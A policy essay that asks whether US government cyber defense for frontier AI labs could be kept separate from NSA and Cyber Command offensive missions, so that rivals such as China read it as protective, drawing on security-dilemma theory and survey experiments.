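# Keeping government cyber defense help for AI labs separate from offensive missions

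## The proposal and the agencies involved

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The leading American labs include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their newest models can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, which gives foreign governments a reason to steal the models and the American government a reason to help protect them. Much of that help comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. A rival state that learns of NSA staff working inside a lab may therefore suspect that they are preparing attacks, even if they are only there to prevent theft. One proposal is to have a public body that does only defensive work protect the labs, but it is far from obvious that a rival would believe the separation was real.

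### What a lab has to guard, and from whom

A lab's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, built its study of lab security around weights because they combine the computing power, data and years of research that make a model expensive to develop. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids these costs. Running the stolen copy takes some computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). It also takes knowledge of the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the copy. But a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a lab has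 some chance of noticing a theft in progress.

Algorithms are harder to protect. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stolen methods could save a competitor years. Insights are found in code, documents and employees' memories, and some are short enough to pass on in conversation. Experts consulted for the study rated human routes, such as recruited insiders and careless talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

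Unreleased models and unfinished research make security at the labs even more important, because outsiders have had no time to prepare for what they can do. Anthropic held back the first version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for fear of misuse. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and finish it. The NSA center that guards AI systems also has to protect them from damage, according to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page. An intruder who can reach a model's training data can corrupt it as well as copy it.

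RAND counted 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to an armed break-in, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The top class consists of well-funded operations by the most capable states. RAND pointed to a remark by former FBI director Christopher Wray implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and to press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The American operations would presumably worry a security officer at a Chinese lab in the same way. A model can also be copied, at least in part, without a break-in. In September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies accused six China-based AI firms of large-scale distillation, which means asking a model a great many questions and training another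 model on the answers.

Companies can handle ordinary criminals with good commercial practice. To defend against the most capable attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures such as rooms that block stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards and tight control over suppliers, and they judge that some of these may be out of reach without government help. Companies also cannot easily tell who is planning to attack them. An NSA official told The Washington Times (2024) that the agency was working with the big frontier companies to share what it knew about states targeting AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed the NSA and other national security bodies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises (test attacks by friendly hackers), help with vetting, better data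 center security, and security research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone". Help of this kind, which makes a developer harder to steal from or sabotage, is called protective assistance.

### Four American bodies

The NSA is part of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It describes its two missions as signals intelligence, which means spying on foreign communications and networks, and cybersecurity, which mainly means protecting military and classified systems and the companies that supply them. It now also tests AI models. Its center for protecting AI, recently renamed from the AI Security Center to the Super Intelligence Security Center, says it applies "a hacker mindset" to defense.

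US Cyber Command conducts the military's operations in cyberspace, which include attacking foreign networks and defending the military's own. Since 2010, one officer at a time has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, an arrangement known as the dual-hat. General Joshua Rudd now holds both posts.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It runs cyber defense for most of the civilian federal government and advises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Because CISA neither spies nor attacks, it is the clearest American example of a defense-only body, meaning a public agency with a legal mission to protect networks and no offensive work. But it has not been at the center of government dealings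 with the labs. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the NSA had access to an early version of Mythos and CISA did not.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It does so under voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI does not carry out spying or cyberattacks, but it also does not defend networks, so the government would have to give it a new job if it wanted CAISI to protect labs.

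### Protecting, spying and attacking

People often lump protecting, spying and attacking together as "cyber". Suppose, to see how they differ, that every server in a foreign data center runs the same remote-management program, and the program has an unpatched flaw. The host country's cyber agency is protecting the data center if it finds the flaw and helps the operator fix it. Another country's intelligence service is spying if it finds the flaw first, uses it to get in, and copies the engineers' messages while leaving everything running. Another country's military unit is attacking if it gets in the same way and shuts off the cooling, so that the machines fail in the middle of a training run.

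Spies and attackers do the same things until the last step, and an operator who discovers an intruder may be unable to tell which one it is. The term "offensive mission" therefore covers both, and the NSA has an offensive mission even though Cyber Command is mainly responsible for disruption and destruction. Defenders need the same knowledge as spies and attackers. A government that learns of a software flaw must choose between having it fixed, which protects everyone who runs the software, and keeping it secret so that its own spies or soldiers can use it. Officials call this an equities decision.

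Testing AI models can also serve both defense and offense. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order directs the NSA to maintain a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Defenders can use the scores to learn what to expect, but an offensive unit could also use them to decide which model to ask for.

### The security dilemma at a lab's door

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another state less secure, or seem to, and so provoke a response. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that 20 NSA employees have begun working at an American AI lab. They may be vetting staff, probing the servers for weak points and warning the company about Chinese hackers, or they may be adapting the lab's model to break into Chinese networks. These activities are hard to tell apart from outside, because the employees come from the same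 agency in either case and need many of the same skills. A friendly test attack, for example, uses much the same tools as a real one.

Chinese leaders who assume the worst might speed up their own military AI work, try harder to steal the model, or prepare to sabotage the lab. American officials, who in this scenario only wanted to keep the model safe, would take any of these as proof that the lab needed more protection. They would send more NSA staff, which would worry China further, and the two governments could keep escalating without either wanting to.

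The suspicion would be plausible. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relayed a New York Times report, based on current and former officials, that the NSA was trying out Mythos both to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) summarized a June 2026 Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use the model for offensive operations. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set the model up. A Chinese analyst would be unlikely to wait for confirmation. The analyst could also read NSPM-11, which the White House published and which contains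 both the offer of protective assistance and an order to bring the most advanced models to intelligence and military staff "without delay".

So the rival's difficulty may not be only a lack of information. In the imagined case, some of the 20 could be guarding the model while others adapt it for attacks, or the same people could be doing both.

### What the proposal is

The proposal is that a government should route its protective assistance to AI developers through a defense-only body, kept separate from the units that spy and attack, so that rival states can recognize the help as protective. Agreement on that sentence can hide a good deal of disagreement, because "separate" has at least four meanings:

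1. Separate heads. One officer would lead the NSA and another would lead Cyber Command, which would end the dual-hat. The NSA would go on guarding labs and spying abroad. Rudd made the point himself in written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026): a split would not change the roles and responsibilities of either post.
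2. Separate agencies. The people who guard labs would leave the NSA for an agency of their own, perhaps still inside the Department of War. The NSA and Cyber Command are already distinct organizations, so the United States has this kind of line between its main spying agency and its main attacking one. It has no such line between the NSA's spies and the NSA's guards.
3. Separate departments. The guards would answer to a different cabinet secretary from the spies and the attackers, as CISA does now.
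4. Limits on what information and staff pass between them. The main tool is an information barrier, a rule with some means of checking it that stops what a protector learns from reaching offensive units. A companion rule might bar someone who has worked inside a lab's defenses from joining an offensive unit for some years.

The first three are about how the agencies are organized, and the last is about how people use what they know. Either kind of separation can exist without the other. Without a barrier, a CISA analyst who found a flaw in a lab's servers could send it to the NSA the same afternoon, and if Chinese data centers ran the same software, the NSA would have gained a way in. Conversely, a strict barrier could in principle divide a single agency. Someone who favors "separation" may therefore want only a second general, or may want a barrier that no existing American agency has around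 it.

A similar dispute has already taken place in Washington over testing AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited reporting that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. According to Horizon, OpenAI was among those who wanted a civilian agency to do it. That approach would separate the work by department, settling who examines a model before release but leaving open who guards the weights afterwards.

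The proposal claims that a rival would judge the help protective, and have less reason to respond, if it saw the help coming from a defense-only body. This doesn't imply that the lab would be safer, and it might be less safe. The NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers comes partly from spying on them, and Rudd told the Senate committee that the agency's AI security center draws on foreign intelligence as well as on cybersecurity and AI research. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. CAISI's record suggests that this is too strong a claim about testing in general, though testing a model is very different from protecting a lab against a foreign intelligence service.

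Under the proposal, the government could keep spying and keep buying models for its intelligence agencies. The NSA could continue to use Mythos under a contract while CISA protected the lab that made it. Even if a rival accepted that this protection was purely defensive, it might still object, because it could no longer steal from a well-protected lab, and the lab would keep whatever lead it had.

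## Theory: when a rival would believe that help is protective

The hope that a defense-only body could reassure a rival goes back to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). Jervis observed that people within a country can make themselves safer without threatening anyone. They can bar their windows or avoid dark streets, and only criminals have reason to mind. States rarely have such options. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Jervis asked when a state could protect itself without threatening others.

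In Jervis's account, how badly states frighten each other depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether the means of defense look different from the means of attack. If attacking is easier and nobody can tell the two apart, even peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. If defending is easier but the two still look alike, as in most of history, states can often stay fairly safe without alarming each other much. If they look different, a peaceful state can buy only defenses, and its neighbors can see what it has bought. Jervis thought a clear line between defense and offense would help more than an advantage for defenders, because it comes close to abolishing the security dilemma rather than only easing it.

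A lab under NSA protection is close to the worst case in this scheme, because the most capable states can probably get past a company's own defenses and the people protecting the lab use much the same tools as attackers. Moving those people to a defense-only body could make their work easier to recognize as defense, but it would not make the lab easier to defend.

Diplomats between the world wars argued over whether anyone can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis conceded that many weapons fit neither label. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they are fired only when enemy aircraft come. But he thought some cases were clear. A fort cannot advance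 into another country, and before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to put guns only at the back of merchant ships so that the ships could not start a fight.

### Forces that cannot attack

In the 1980s a group of European peace researchers and military thinkers, many of them West German or Danish, tried to design whole armies on this principle. Under their approach, known as non-offensive defense, a country's forces would be structurally unable to attack, so its neighbors would not have to guess at its intentions. The West German Horst Afheldt proposed spreading small infantry teams with anti-tank missiles across the country, each defending its own area. Together the teams might have worn down an invading tank army, but they could not have invaded another country. Jervis had already described forces with similar limits, such as citizen militias that mobilize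 slowly and have little will to fight abroad.

It is less clear what "structurally unable" could mean for an agency. An agency that could not attack would have no stock of secret software flaws, no servers abroad from which to launch intrusions, no operators trained to hide in foreign networks, and no legal power to enter them. Legal limits are the easiest of these restraints to arrange but also the weakest, because a secret order could lift them without any visible change. Acquiring servers and training operators takes longer, and a rival might get some warning if it could see the effort.

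A fort cannot move to support an attack, but an agency can share its knowledge of a software flaw and still keep it. Even an agency that cannot attack can therefore help others do so. An information barrier is the equivalent of a fort's immobility because it keeps knowledge where it is. The closest equivalent to Wilson's rear-facing guns might be a duty to report every flaw to the software's maker immediately. The lab would get a fix, and the flaw would soon be useless to attackers.

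The proposal for AI labs is also narrower than non-offensive defense, whose planners wanted to rebuild a country's entire military. Jervis argued that a state relying mostly on defensive weapons could not menace others. But the proposal leaves the government's spying and offensive cyber missions in place, so separation can at most persuade a rival that the help itself is protective. The rival could still regard the United States as dangerous.

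### What makes a signal convincing

Any government can claim that its help is protective. A simple model of when a rival should believe this claim has two kinds of state. A protective state may well have offensive units, but it keeps what its defenders learn from the labs away from them. An exploitative state uses lab protection as cover for its offensive units or as a source of information for them. Real governments may fall in between or change from year to year, but the two extremes make the logic easier to follow.

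In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make their words believable. They can sink costs by paying up front, as when a state mobilizes troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that will hurt them politically if they break it. A government sinks costs when it sets up a new agency with its own buildings and staff. A president who publicly promises that the people defending labs will never pass secrets to military hackers is trying to tie his hands.

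That promise is weaker than it sounds, because voters would punish a leader for breaking it only if someone discovered the breach, which would be secret, and voters cared about it. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) notes that publics tend to punish leaders more for making concessions than for showing strength, so breaking a promise to a rival may do a leader little political harm at home. He concludes that states find it harder to signal good intentions than to signal a willingness to fight.

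A new agency also keeps costing money after it opens. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) calls fixed costs that a state will pay in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, "installment costs." Most of the cost of a separate lab-protection agency would be installment costs, since the agency would have to employ people whose skills the NSA already has. A rival would have to guess whether the next Congress would keep paying for these staff.

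Yoder explains that an informative signal has to burden a dishonest sender but need not burden an honest one, so expense alone is not enough. For lab protection, a signal distinguishes a protective state from an exploitative one if the protective state gains by sending it and the exploitative state loses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that either kind of state gains 10 points if the rival believes its help is protective, because the rival then responds more calmly. Each state loses 4 points to the expense and disruption of reorganizing. The exploitative state loses another 3 because its hackers get tips from the lab more slowly. The protective state comes out 6 points ahead and the exploitative state 3 points ahead, so both reorganize and the rival learns nothing. Now suppose the reorganization also includes a strict information barrier with inspections. Running the barrier takes 1 more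 point from each state. It also cuts the hackers off completely, which raises the exploitative state's additional loss from 3 points to 12. The protective state still comes out 5 points ahead, but the exploitative state would end up 7 points behind, so it does not reorganize.

The result assumes that both states value being believed equally. An exploitative state may value it more, since a trusting rival is easier to exploit. If being believed were worth 20 points to that state instead of 10, it would come out 3 points ahead even with the barrier, so it would accept the inspections. Yoder describes a version of this problem for rising states, which have strong reasons to behave well while they are still vulnerable, whatever they plan to do later. He uses this to explain why American observers in the early 2000s struggled to interpret China's cooperative behavior. If Chinese leaders expect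 frontier AI to make the United States much stronger, they have the same reason to distrust an American gesture now.

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, studied how wary states can reassure each other. His *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) concludes that trustworthy states can do so if they are willing to take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones are. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of his model. In each round, both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate, for example by leaving each other's labs alone. A state that cooperates while the other cheats loses 1 point, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. A benign state gets 2 points when both cooperate and 1 point when it cheats a partner who cooperates. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed, so it prefers to cheat whatever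 the other does.

In a single round with these payoffs, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be benign. States with less trust need to start with a smaller round. Its stakes must be low enough for a benign state to risk losing them, but high enough that a hostile state would rather take them than cooperate and wait for the second round. If each side starts out 20% confident that the other is benign, the first round should be worth between 40% and about 67% of the second. At 10% confidence, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. A suitable first step always exists in the model, but very suspicious states have little room for error in choosing it.

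### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on a rival's beliefs. Suppose a rival starts out 50% confident that American help to labs is protective. It thinks a protective state would separate its defensive units from its offensive ones 90% of the time, and that an exploitative state would do so 60% of the time because reorganizing is easy.

If 50 of 100 such governments are protective and 50 are exploitative, a rival starts out 50% confident that any one of them is protective. If 45 of the protective governments and 30 of the exploitative ones separate their agencies, seeing a separation raises that confidence only to 60%, because 45 of the 75 governments that separate are protective. But if checks on the barrier make separation so unattractive to exploitative governments that only 10% of them separate, the rival would see 45 protective governments and 5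 exploitative ones doing so, and its confidence would rise to 90%.

| | Separation alone | Separation with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective states that do it | 90% | 90% |
| Exploitative states that do it | 60% | 10% |
| Rival's confidence if it sees it | 60% | 90% |
| Rival's confidence if it does not | 20% | 10% |

The bottom row can matter as much as the one above it. If a rival expects nearly every protective state to separate its agencies, a government that refuses looks bad, even if separating would have earned it little credit. The rival's initial confidence also matters. If it starts at 10%, it rises to only 14% after an easy reorganization and to 50% after one with checks.

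Whether 60% confidence is enough depends on how much the rival would lose by cooperating with a cheat. With the payoffs in Kydd's game, a benign rival would cooperate at 60%. If that loss were 7 points instead of 1, it would need 87.5% confidence, and only the version with checks would lead it to cooperate. A hostile rival would cheat at any level of confidence.

The 10% in the example is the rival's own estimate of how often an exploitative state would accept the checks. That estimate would not necessarily fall if American inspectors convinced Congress that the barrier held, because officials in Beijing might assume that the inspectors were helping to hide any exploitation.

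### The four levels of separation

A rival could easily see whether the NSA and Cyber Command had separate heads, since the government announces who leads them. But the separation would be very easy to fake, because the two heads could still coordinate privately. Exploitative states would appoint separate heads almost as often as protective states would, so the change should barely raise a rival's confidence that the help is protective.

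Moving the guards into a separate agency would give a rival more to see, such as a law, a budget and a payroll. The move would be expensive, but it would cost both kinds of state about the same. An exploitative government would lose only some convenience, because its hackers would have to ask another agency for what they used to get from a colleague. The 60% in the worked example is meant for a case like this.

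A separate department would be somewhat harder to fake. Its secretary would have a budget and a reputation to defend, and more people would have to keep quiet about any secret channel back to the hackers. Much may depend on who orders the change. The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* argues that policymakers believe an adversary's reassurances when its leaders risk their own political position by giving up some control at home. By that standard, a president who let Congress write the separation into law would be more persuasive than one who signed an order they could quietly cancel.

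Reorganizing carries less risk than the usual gestures between rivals, such as cutting arms. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, that domestic policies can reveal a state's intentions abroad without leaving it open to exploitation. The United States could move the staff who defend AI labs to another department without waiting for China to reciprocate. But China could learn about American intentions from the move only if an exploitative government would dislike making it, and such a government could accept the reorganization as long as it kept getting tips from the defenders.

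An information barrier would take away what an exploitative state wants, so such a state would lose more by faking it than by faking any other level of separation. But a barrier is also the hardest level to observe, because outsiders cannot see whether analysts are withholding information from offensive teams. A rival would need indirect evidence. If the guards had to report every flaw they found to the software's maker, Chinese engineers who ran the same software could count the repairs and compare them with flaws they had found themselves, but they still could not count the flaws that the guards kept back. The visible forms of separation might make the barrier easier to police, since an inspector can check traffic between two departments more easily than conversations in one office.

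### Defenders who break in

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that any reorganization could fully separate defense from offense. States that may want to attack a network in a crisis have to break in long beforehand, because finding a way in and learning how the network works take time. But states also break into foreign networks to defend their own. The best warning of a hacking campaign often comes from inside the hackers' computers, where a defender can see their tools and targets. A state that discovers an intruder usually cannot tell whether the intruder was preparing an attack or gathering information for defense. Even an intruder who came only to watch could later use the same access to attack.

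Jervis saw the same difficulty in research on hunting submarines. A state that keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines has a good defensive reason to do this research, because it needs to know whether its own submarines are safe, but the research also helps it hunt the other side's.

Lab protection has the same need. A warning that Chinese hackers are about to go after a particular American lab may well come from an NSA intrusion in China. A defense-only body could receive such warnings without breaking into anything itself, and it could be barred from passing any information back. That rule would be awkward to keep, since NSA analysts can write better warnings if they know which programs the lab runs and which attacks it has already seen. And a Chinese security team that finds American spyware on its own machines will object to it whoever guards the lab, so separation can at best clarify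 what the guards are doing at the lab itself.

### The price of a convincing signal

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a peaceful state must often make itself more vulnerable to an aggressor to prove its motives. He illustrates this with the naval race between Britain and Germany, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies. He thinks reassurance is no easier under the conditions Jervis considered best for peace, when defense can be told apart from offense and works better than it. Aggressive states then buy defenses too, so buying them doesn't prove that a state is peaceful, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. In his view, a state can show its motives safely only if defense can be told apart from offense and neither has the advantage.

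A government would want to keep an AI model safe from Chinese thieves whether or not it planned to use the model against China, so China can infer little about American intentions from good lab security. To give China better evidence, the United States would have to give up some security. It might keep NSA testers out of the labs, which could leave flaws for Chinese hackers to find, or let outsiders inspect the barrier between defensive help and offensive missions, which might show them how the defenses work.

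Protective states may then hesitate, which weakens the signal for everyone. In the worked example, if only 30% of protective states would accept separation with checks, rather than 90%, a rival that sees this arrangement becomes 75% confident that the help is protective, instead of 90%. A rival that does not see it is 44% confident, close to where it began, because most protective states would also have declined.

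Yoder and Haynes call this a "Goldilocks problem" because a gesture may be too dangerous for honest states to make, or so safe that dishonest ones make it too. Kydd's model implies that a gesture between these extremes is always available. Others doubt this, including Rosato, who concludes in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in the dilemma and almost always respond by competing. The experiments discussed next partly support each side.

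For AI labs, the size of the problem depends on what the government gives up. Banning the NSA from lab protection would hurt a protective state considerably, because the lab would lose skilled help. A one-way barrier, which let the NSA send warnings and advice to the lab but kept anything the guards learned from reaching offensive units, would hurt it less. The state's spies would miss some flaws they could have used, but the lab would keep most of its protection. An exploitative state would lose its reason for helping the lab. On theory alone, then, a one-way barrier looks like a better signal than a new department, provided a rival can check it.

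### When the rival fears the model

Even if all of this worked and Chinese leaders became certain that the people guarding American labs did nothing else, they might still want the guards gone. A rival that fears what a model can do has no reason to want that model protected, and may prefer incompetent guards to ones it trusts to do only defense.

Jervis recognized this problem in older weapons. He wrote that criminals can wear bulletproof vests as well as policemen. He also cited Churchill's report of a German foreign minister who said in 1936 that Germany's western fortifications would change the politics of Central Europe once countries there realized that France could no longer enter Germany to help them. The problem was more acute with nuclear weapons, because a country that could shield its cities from missiles might threaten others without fear of retaliation. That was one reason the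 United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, and it was why some arms controllers opposed shields over cities but accepted them over missile silos.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related argument about AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner lasting dominance. The methods they describe range from spying and tampering with training to cyberattacks on power and cooling and even bombing data centers. They think this shared threat could restrain everyone, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation has, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. On this view, states will want to keep the ability to sabotage each other's AI projects, so a lab that China could not sabotage would be like a city under a missile shield, and a defense-only body that protected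 labs very well would make matters worse.

Hendrycks and his coauthors want labs protected enough to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In principle, a government could guard the weights closely against theft and leave the data center's cooling exposed to sabotage, but much of the work that prevents theft also prevents sabotage. For example, an employee who has secretly agreed to help a foreign service could copy the weights or corrupt the training data, and the same vetting would catch the employee in either case.

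The objection is serious, but intent still matters. Capability determines how much harm a rival could suffer, and beliefs about intent determine how likely that harm seems. In Yoder's account of shifting power, a declining state accommodates rising states whose goals it thinks are compatible with its own, and tries to hold back the others while it is still in a good position to do so. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China would lose 20 points through risk and retaliation if it sabotaged an American lab, and 100 points if it left the lab alone and the United States then used the model against it. Sabotage is the better choice if Chinese leaders think the chance of such use is above 20%. At 40% they would attack the lab, and at 10% they would leave it alone. Reassurance can achieve less when the model is more powerful, because the possible harm is greater. If that harm were 500 points,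 they would attack even at 10%.

The reply is also weak because separation is evidence only about what the guards do with what they learn, while the chance in this calculation concerns how the United States would use the model. Yoder points out that a rival often cannot tell which concern lies behind a friendly act. Washington might separate the guards to calm China, to please the labs' foreign customers or to settle a quarrel between departments. Whatever the reason, the NSA could still use the same lab's model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

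Successful defense could also weaken Washington's motive for restraint. In Yoder's analysis, a state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival could otherwise protect itself in ways that harm that state. China's ability to steal from or sabotage American labs is part of why Washington has reason to care how China views the labs' government defenders. If protection became nearly perfect, Washington would have less to fear from Chinese suspicion and less reason to maintain checks on those defenders.

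Separation may do more to reduce the fear of an attack already under way. Jervis argued that states with a margin of safety can wait rather than react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. If Chinese intelligence learned during a crisis over Taiwan that 20 American officials had just moved into a lab, China's leaders might have only days to decide whether the officials were guards or hackers. A barrier that China had watched for years would give them some reason to think the officials were guards, even if the leaders disliked the model as much as ever.

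## Experiments and archives on how signals of restraint are read

The worked example above assumed a rival that updates its beliefs like a careful statistician. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested how people actually respond, using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals mostly reassured the respondents who were least suspicious to begin with. The most suspicious changed their minds less, so the same news drove opinions further apart. The researchers call this motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept news that fits one's view of the world and dismiss news that doesn't.

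The worked example accounted for a rival's starting confidence, but it assumed that trusting and suspicious observers would agree on how strong the signal was as evidence. A suspicious official might decide that an exploitative state would accept checks on an information barrier 80% of the time, rather than 10%, because it could fool the inspectors. If that official starts out 10% confident that the help is protective, seeing the checks raises that confidence to 11%, not 50%.

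People also seem to need less evidence to judge a foreign state hostile than to judge it friendly. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that respondents took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as good evidence of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials think the same way, one credible report of a lab guard passing secrets to American hackers could outweigh years of clean conduct.

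### Playing the security dilemma for money

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired two players and assigned each a type, benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The second round paid each player up to a dollar, and the first round's stakes ranged from a fifth of the second's to twice the second's. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

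Riskier gestures were better evidence that a player was benign. About half of all players were benign. When the first round was worth least, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, which is not much better than chance. When it was worth most, they made nearly 85%. Players also gained more trust in their partner after a riskier gesture. But benign players were much less willing to risk a gesture when the stakes were high, so benign pairs were most likely to end up cooperating after a first round of moderate value, as Kydd's model predicts.

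But they cooperated far less often than the model predicts. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes, some of which should have let every benign pair cooperate according to the model. Kydd seems to be right that a well-chosen gesture helps, but Rosato's pessimism fits the results when trust was low.

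Yoder and Haynes meant this to be an easy test. The players had no history with each other, knew the true odds and could see exactly what their partner had done. A Chinese official judging an American information barrier would have none of these advantages.

### Chinese and American respondents

Bell and Quek (2025) ran the experiment closest to the idea behind a defense-only body, reported in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* They surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted respondents to consider factors that theorists expect to calm rivals. One was Jervis's main hope, that people can tell defense from offense. Others were trade ties, nuclear weapons and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts seemed to reduce threat perceptions easily.

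Bell and Quek's result is discouraging for the proposal, but reading a prompt is a weak substitute for seeing a rival change its behavior. A Chinese respondent could agree that defense sometimes looks different from offense and still believe that American forces exist to attack. The result is therefore stronger evidence against general talk about defensive purposes than against a barrier that China could check.

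Asking people to see things from the other side may not help either. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this with the Chinese and American publics in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often toward escalation. A summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page adds that the exercise can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals. A Chinese analyst who imagines guarding an American lab might conclude, correctly, that the guards want to preserve America's lead. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of research on how Americans and Chinese see each other, also warns against relying on empathy to correct misperception.

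American officials may overrate their own signals, too. In experiments that Quek published in 2016, players with strong resolve were more likely to pay a cost to show it, but the players on the receiving end did not give way as the senders expected. In his later experiments, all four kinds of costly signal he tested could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only one kind also worked when they were low. A new lab-protection agency would mostly involve a different kind, installment costs, so a small office with a modest budget might persuade nobody.

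Quek also found that leaders lose public support if they promise not to fight and then enter a conflict. This makes a president's promise to keep the staff who defend AI labs separate from offensive hackers somewhat more credible, provided that the public would learn of a breach.

### Officials and experts

Experiments on ordinary citizens may be a fair guide to how officials think, even though citizens do not decide whether to sabotage a data center. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. In a 2018 experiment that Kertzer ran with Keren Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon on members of Israel's parliament, sunk costs and tied hands both affected how determined the lawmakers thought a foreign state was. How credible they found these signals depended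 on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. However, the experiment tested signals of willingness to fight, not of good intentions.

Two studies of American experts examine reassurance directly. *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023) surveyed 813 people at think tanks and advocacy groups and 551 members of the public. Everyone read about an unnamed, undemocratic country that was growing fast and investing heavily abroad. In some versions its projects followed international good practice and helped ordinary people, and in others they broke the usual rules and enriched local elites. The survey separately varied whether the country's leaders said they were satisfied with the existing international order.

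The country's behavior mattered much more than its words. Among the experts, 56% saw the badly behaved country as a threat to American security, against 30% for the well-behaved one. Friendly speeches lowered the share who saw a threat by a further 15 percentage points if the country behaved well, but made no detectable difference if it behaved badly. Even when the country followed the rules, 43% of the experts expected it to try to change the international order in ways that would hurt the United States.

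The survey experiment in *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston 2026) named China as the country. In December 2022, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,270 American experts, including 255 who had held fairly senior government posts, and 1,931 members of the public. All respondents read that China's foreign minister had said worries about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure program, were overstated. One group read nothing more. The others also read that China was forgiving and restructuring African debts, that everyone could gain from the program, or that criticism of it was hypocritical. Respondents then rated the threat from the program from 0 to 6.

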